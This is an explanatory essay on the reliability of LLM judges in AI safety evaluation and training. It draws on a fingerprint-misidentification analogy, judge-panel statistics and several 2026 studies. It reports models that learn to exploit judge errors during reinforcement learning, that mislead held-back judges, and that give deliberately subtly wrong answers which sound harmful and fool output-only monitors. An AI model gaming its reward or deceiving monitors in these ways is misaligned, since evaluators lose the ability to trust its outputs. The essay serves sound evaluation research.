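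After the error, the FBI Laboratory reviewed earlier identifications made through database searches with digital prints. AI researchers could similarly recheck published attack success rates, starting with the attacks that involved the most attempts.

The comparison with fingerprints works less well for training, because training changes a model's outputs to get better verdicts, whereas the fingerprints in a database don't change to match a crime-scene print.

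### Training a model against a judge

In reinforcement learning, a developer has a model answer many requests, scores the answers, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. If a judge provides the scores, training also rewards answers that the judge wrongly scores highly. Suppose a judge passes 90% of one unusual kind of harmful output, and this kind makes up 1% of a model's harmful outputs. These errors add 0.9 percentage points to the judge's false negative rate. If training raises the share to 50%, they add 45 points.

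Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, studied which errors a model learns to exploit. They trained a small Qwen model on mathematics problems, using a judge's verdict as the only reward. The judges were accurate on the model's ordinary answers, but most of them accepted some kinds of empty answer as correct. (Lyu and colleagues call these false positives. Under the definitions here they are false negatives, since the judge passes an untrue answer.) The prediction was that the model would first exploit the kind of empty answer with the highest

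exposure = answers per training step × share of answers of that kind × chance that the judge accepts them.

Suppose a model is trained on 256 answers per step. If one kind of bad answer makes up 3% of them and the judge wrongly accepts it 40% of the time, it is rewarded about three times per step. A second kind that makes up 0.5% of answers and is accepted 90% of the time is rewarded about once. The model should therefore learn the first kind sooner, even though the judge is worse at catching the second.

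The model exploited the judge in 12 of the 36 main runs. In all 12, it started with the kind of answer that had the highest exposure, but in six of them the judge accepted another kind more often. The judge's overall accuracy was a poor predictor of whether the model would exploit it. On hard problems, the model exploited a judge with 97.9% accuracy in all three runs, but a related judge with 93.3% accuracy in only one of three. It never exploited a judge on easy problems, where a wrongly accepted answer gains less because many correct answers also earn rewards.

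These results show which error a model is likely to find first, but they provide little evidence of how often this happens in ordinary training. Lyu and colleagues had to train the model beforehand to give some empty answers, because it rarely produced any by itself. Without this preparation, the model exploited nothing within 300 training steps.

Choosing a judge because it did best on a few cases can cause a milder version of the same problem, even when nobody has trained a model to exploit the judge. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), developers tuned a judge's prompt until it agreed with human labels on 80% of a 15-item subset. On the full set of 54, it agreed on 51.9%. If the full set included the original 15, agreement on the other 39 was about 41%.

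### When a second judge is misled too

One check is to run a judge that plays no part in the training on the trained model's outputs. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b as this held-back judge. They first trained smaller judges to imitate its scores, then trained other models against the smaller judges.

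Some of the smaller judges gave a score immediately, while others reasoned first. With both types, the trained models eventually earned almost the highest possible score from the judge used in training. The held-back judge's scores rose and then fell when the training judge didn't reason, which revealed the problem, but they kept rising when it did.

The researchers found that a Llama model trained against a reasoning judge had learned to mislead the held-back judge as well. It used the same strategy in all of the more than 100 outputs they inspected. Rewriting the held-back judge's prompt to warn about the strategy did not help. A third judge, GPT-4.1, also preferred this model's creative writing to that of a much stronger model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, about 90% of the time.

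The held-back judge was not fully independent, because the reasoning judges had learned from its written reasoning. When Liu and colleagues trained reasoning judges without that material, the held-back judge again gave low scores to the models trained against them. This overlap explains part of the failure, but GPT-4.1 was also misled despite having no role in the training. A gap between the two judges' scores is therefore a useful warning, but the absence of a gap is only weak evidence that the scores can be trusted.

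Ordinary validation would not have revealed the difference, because one judge that reasoned and one that did not agreed nearly equally with the held-back judge before training (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.89 and 0.90).

### Answers that only sound harmful

A model can also mislead judges without being trained to. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* found that some models respond to harmful requests with answers that sound dangerous but contain deliberate, subtle mistakes that make them useless. These answers misled every output-only monitor tested. More capable models wrote more convincing answers of this kind. How often models did this varied unpredictably, even within a model family, and the researchers found no clear cause.

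If "harmful" means giving real help, each flag on such an answer is a false positive, and the attack success rate is too high. An expert who spots the mistakes could make the opposite error and conclude that the model lacks dangerous knowledge, when it may be withholding the right answer. The researchers could reliably detect the behaviour with probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, but outside evaluators often don't have access to that activity.

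Even an obviously useless answer can mislead a judge. Pandey, Jin and colleagues (2026) describe a chatbot that explains how to send hate mail to a public figure, with advice such as using invisible stamps that exist only on Tuesdays. Four safety judges labeled the answer harmful, but a human did not.

Outputs can also cause judges to make the more dangerous error of passing harmful content as safe. *Know Thy Judge* reports that deliberate manipulation made some judges do this for 100% of harmful outputs.

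### Why a panel repeats its members' errors

Requiring several judges to agree reduces false flags much less when the judges make the same mistakes. Suppose three judges each wrongly flag 1% of safe outputs, and a panel flags an output only if all three agree. If their errors were independent, the panel would wrongly flag one safe output in a million, and a search through 1,000 safe outputs would have a 0.1% chance of finding one that the panel wrongly flags. But if a tenth of each judge's false flags fall on outputs that the other two also wrongly flag, the panel's false positive rate is about 0.1%, and that chance rises to about 63%.

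Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how often judges share errors. They summarise a panel of n judges, whose errors have an average correlation of r, by its effective number of judges:

effective number = n / [1 + (n − 1)r].

Their main panel of ten judges had an average correlation of 0.21, so it was equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. In another panel, GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right 91% to 93% of the time on a general test of judges, but they made the same errors 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Using different companies' models did not help much, since their errors were about as correlated as those of three Gemini models.

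The next table shows the results on 300 pairs of responses from a safety dataset, PKU-SafeRLHF.

| Panel | Judges | Effective number | Average accuracy of one judge | Accuracy of majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small open models | 10 | 2.95 | 63% | 66.3% |
| Gemini models | 3 | 1.82 | 65% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 3 | 1.37 | 71% | 68.0% |
| Six leading models and five small ones | 11 | 3.11 | 67% | 71.3% |

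The three strongest judges did slightly worse as a panel than they did individually, on average. The mixed panel did best here, but with 300 pairs the difference could easily be due to chance. On the general test, the mixed panel was slightly less accurate than the three strongest judges.

Evaluators can also overstate the strength of a result by counting every vote as a separate observation. In up to 28% of the comparisons by Hossain and colleagues, this made one system look significantly better, but the difference was not significant in a test that counted each pair of responses once.

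*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found even less independence among nine judges from seven model families. The judges decided whether one sentence follows from another, and the majority view of 100 people counted as the right answer. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with the 99.99% expected from independent judges. The best single judge matched or beat the panel on every dataset, and more sophisticated ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges. The test deliberately included many items on which people disagreed, so some of the shared "errors" may have been defensible answers.

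Safety judges also share errors. In the audit by Schwinn and colleagues, the four judges agreed almost unanimously on several of the harmful requests but were consistently wrong. The researchers held out one judge at a time and measured its accuracy on outputs that the other three had all misjudged. For three of the judges, accuracy fell from 54% to 17%, from 59% to 30%, and from 51% to 23%. If the errors had been independent, accuracy should have stayed about the same.

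A shared bias toward one verdict could explain much of this drop. Suppose every judge flags 90% of outputs regardless of content. Nearly all the outputs that three of them misjudge will be safe, and the fourth judge will get only 10% of those right. This can happen without the judges misreading the same passages, but a majority vote still would not correct the bias.

Asking the same judge repeatedly and taking a majority vote can even increase the share of wrong answers it accepts. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) gives an example in which 60% of wrong answers each have a 75% chance of being accepted on any call, and the other 40% each have a 5% chance. A single call accepts 47% of all wrong answers on average, but a majority vote over many calls accepts 60%, because it almost always accepts the first group and almost never accepts the second. If 40% of all answers are correct and the checker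 accepts the same 90% of those on every call, majority voting lowers the share of accepted answers that are correct from 56% to 50%.

The Mayfield case shows that human experts can share errors for the same reason. The two men's prints were similar enough to confuse all four examiners who declared the match. The second and third knew that a colleague had already done so, and the third admitted that this had biased him. But the Inspector General did not find enough evidence to blame the FBI's checking procedure, partly because the fourth examiner, the court's expert, had no reason to protect the FBI and made the same mistake.

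### Testing after the selection

Evaluators could try to allow for selection in advance with a worst-case bound. To keep the chance of a false success below 5% over 1,000 tries, a judge would need a false positive rate below about 0.005%. By the formula for a perfect score, showing this would take more than 58,000 labelled safe outputs with no errors, and the result would apply only to outputs like those in the test. For a model trained against the judge, the bound would have to cover every kind of output the model might learn to produce. If any of those kinds always gets past the judge, the bound on the false negative rate is 100%, which is uninformative.

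The exposure measure is more practical, because a developer can use it to decide which known weaknesses to fix before training. Lyu and colleagues tested this by blocking one kind of empty answer with a fixed rule, and correctly predicted in three of four runs which kind the model would exploit instead. But a developer can calculate exposure only for weaknesses that someone has already found.

If people review outputs after selection or training, they don't have to guess what the model will learn. If they label a random sample of 300 outputs that the judge passed and find none harmful, the harmful share of all passed outputs is probably below 1%, however the training shaped them. Further training would require a new sample, because the model may have learned something else. The reviewers also need enough expertise to recognise an answer that only sounds harmful or only sounds safe. They should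 not know the judge's verdict. The experts whom the FBI asked to study the Mayfield error similarly recommended hiding the first examiner's conclusion from the second.
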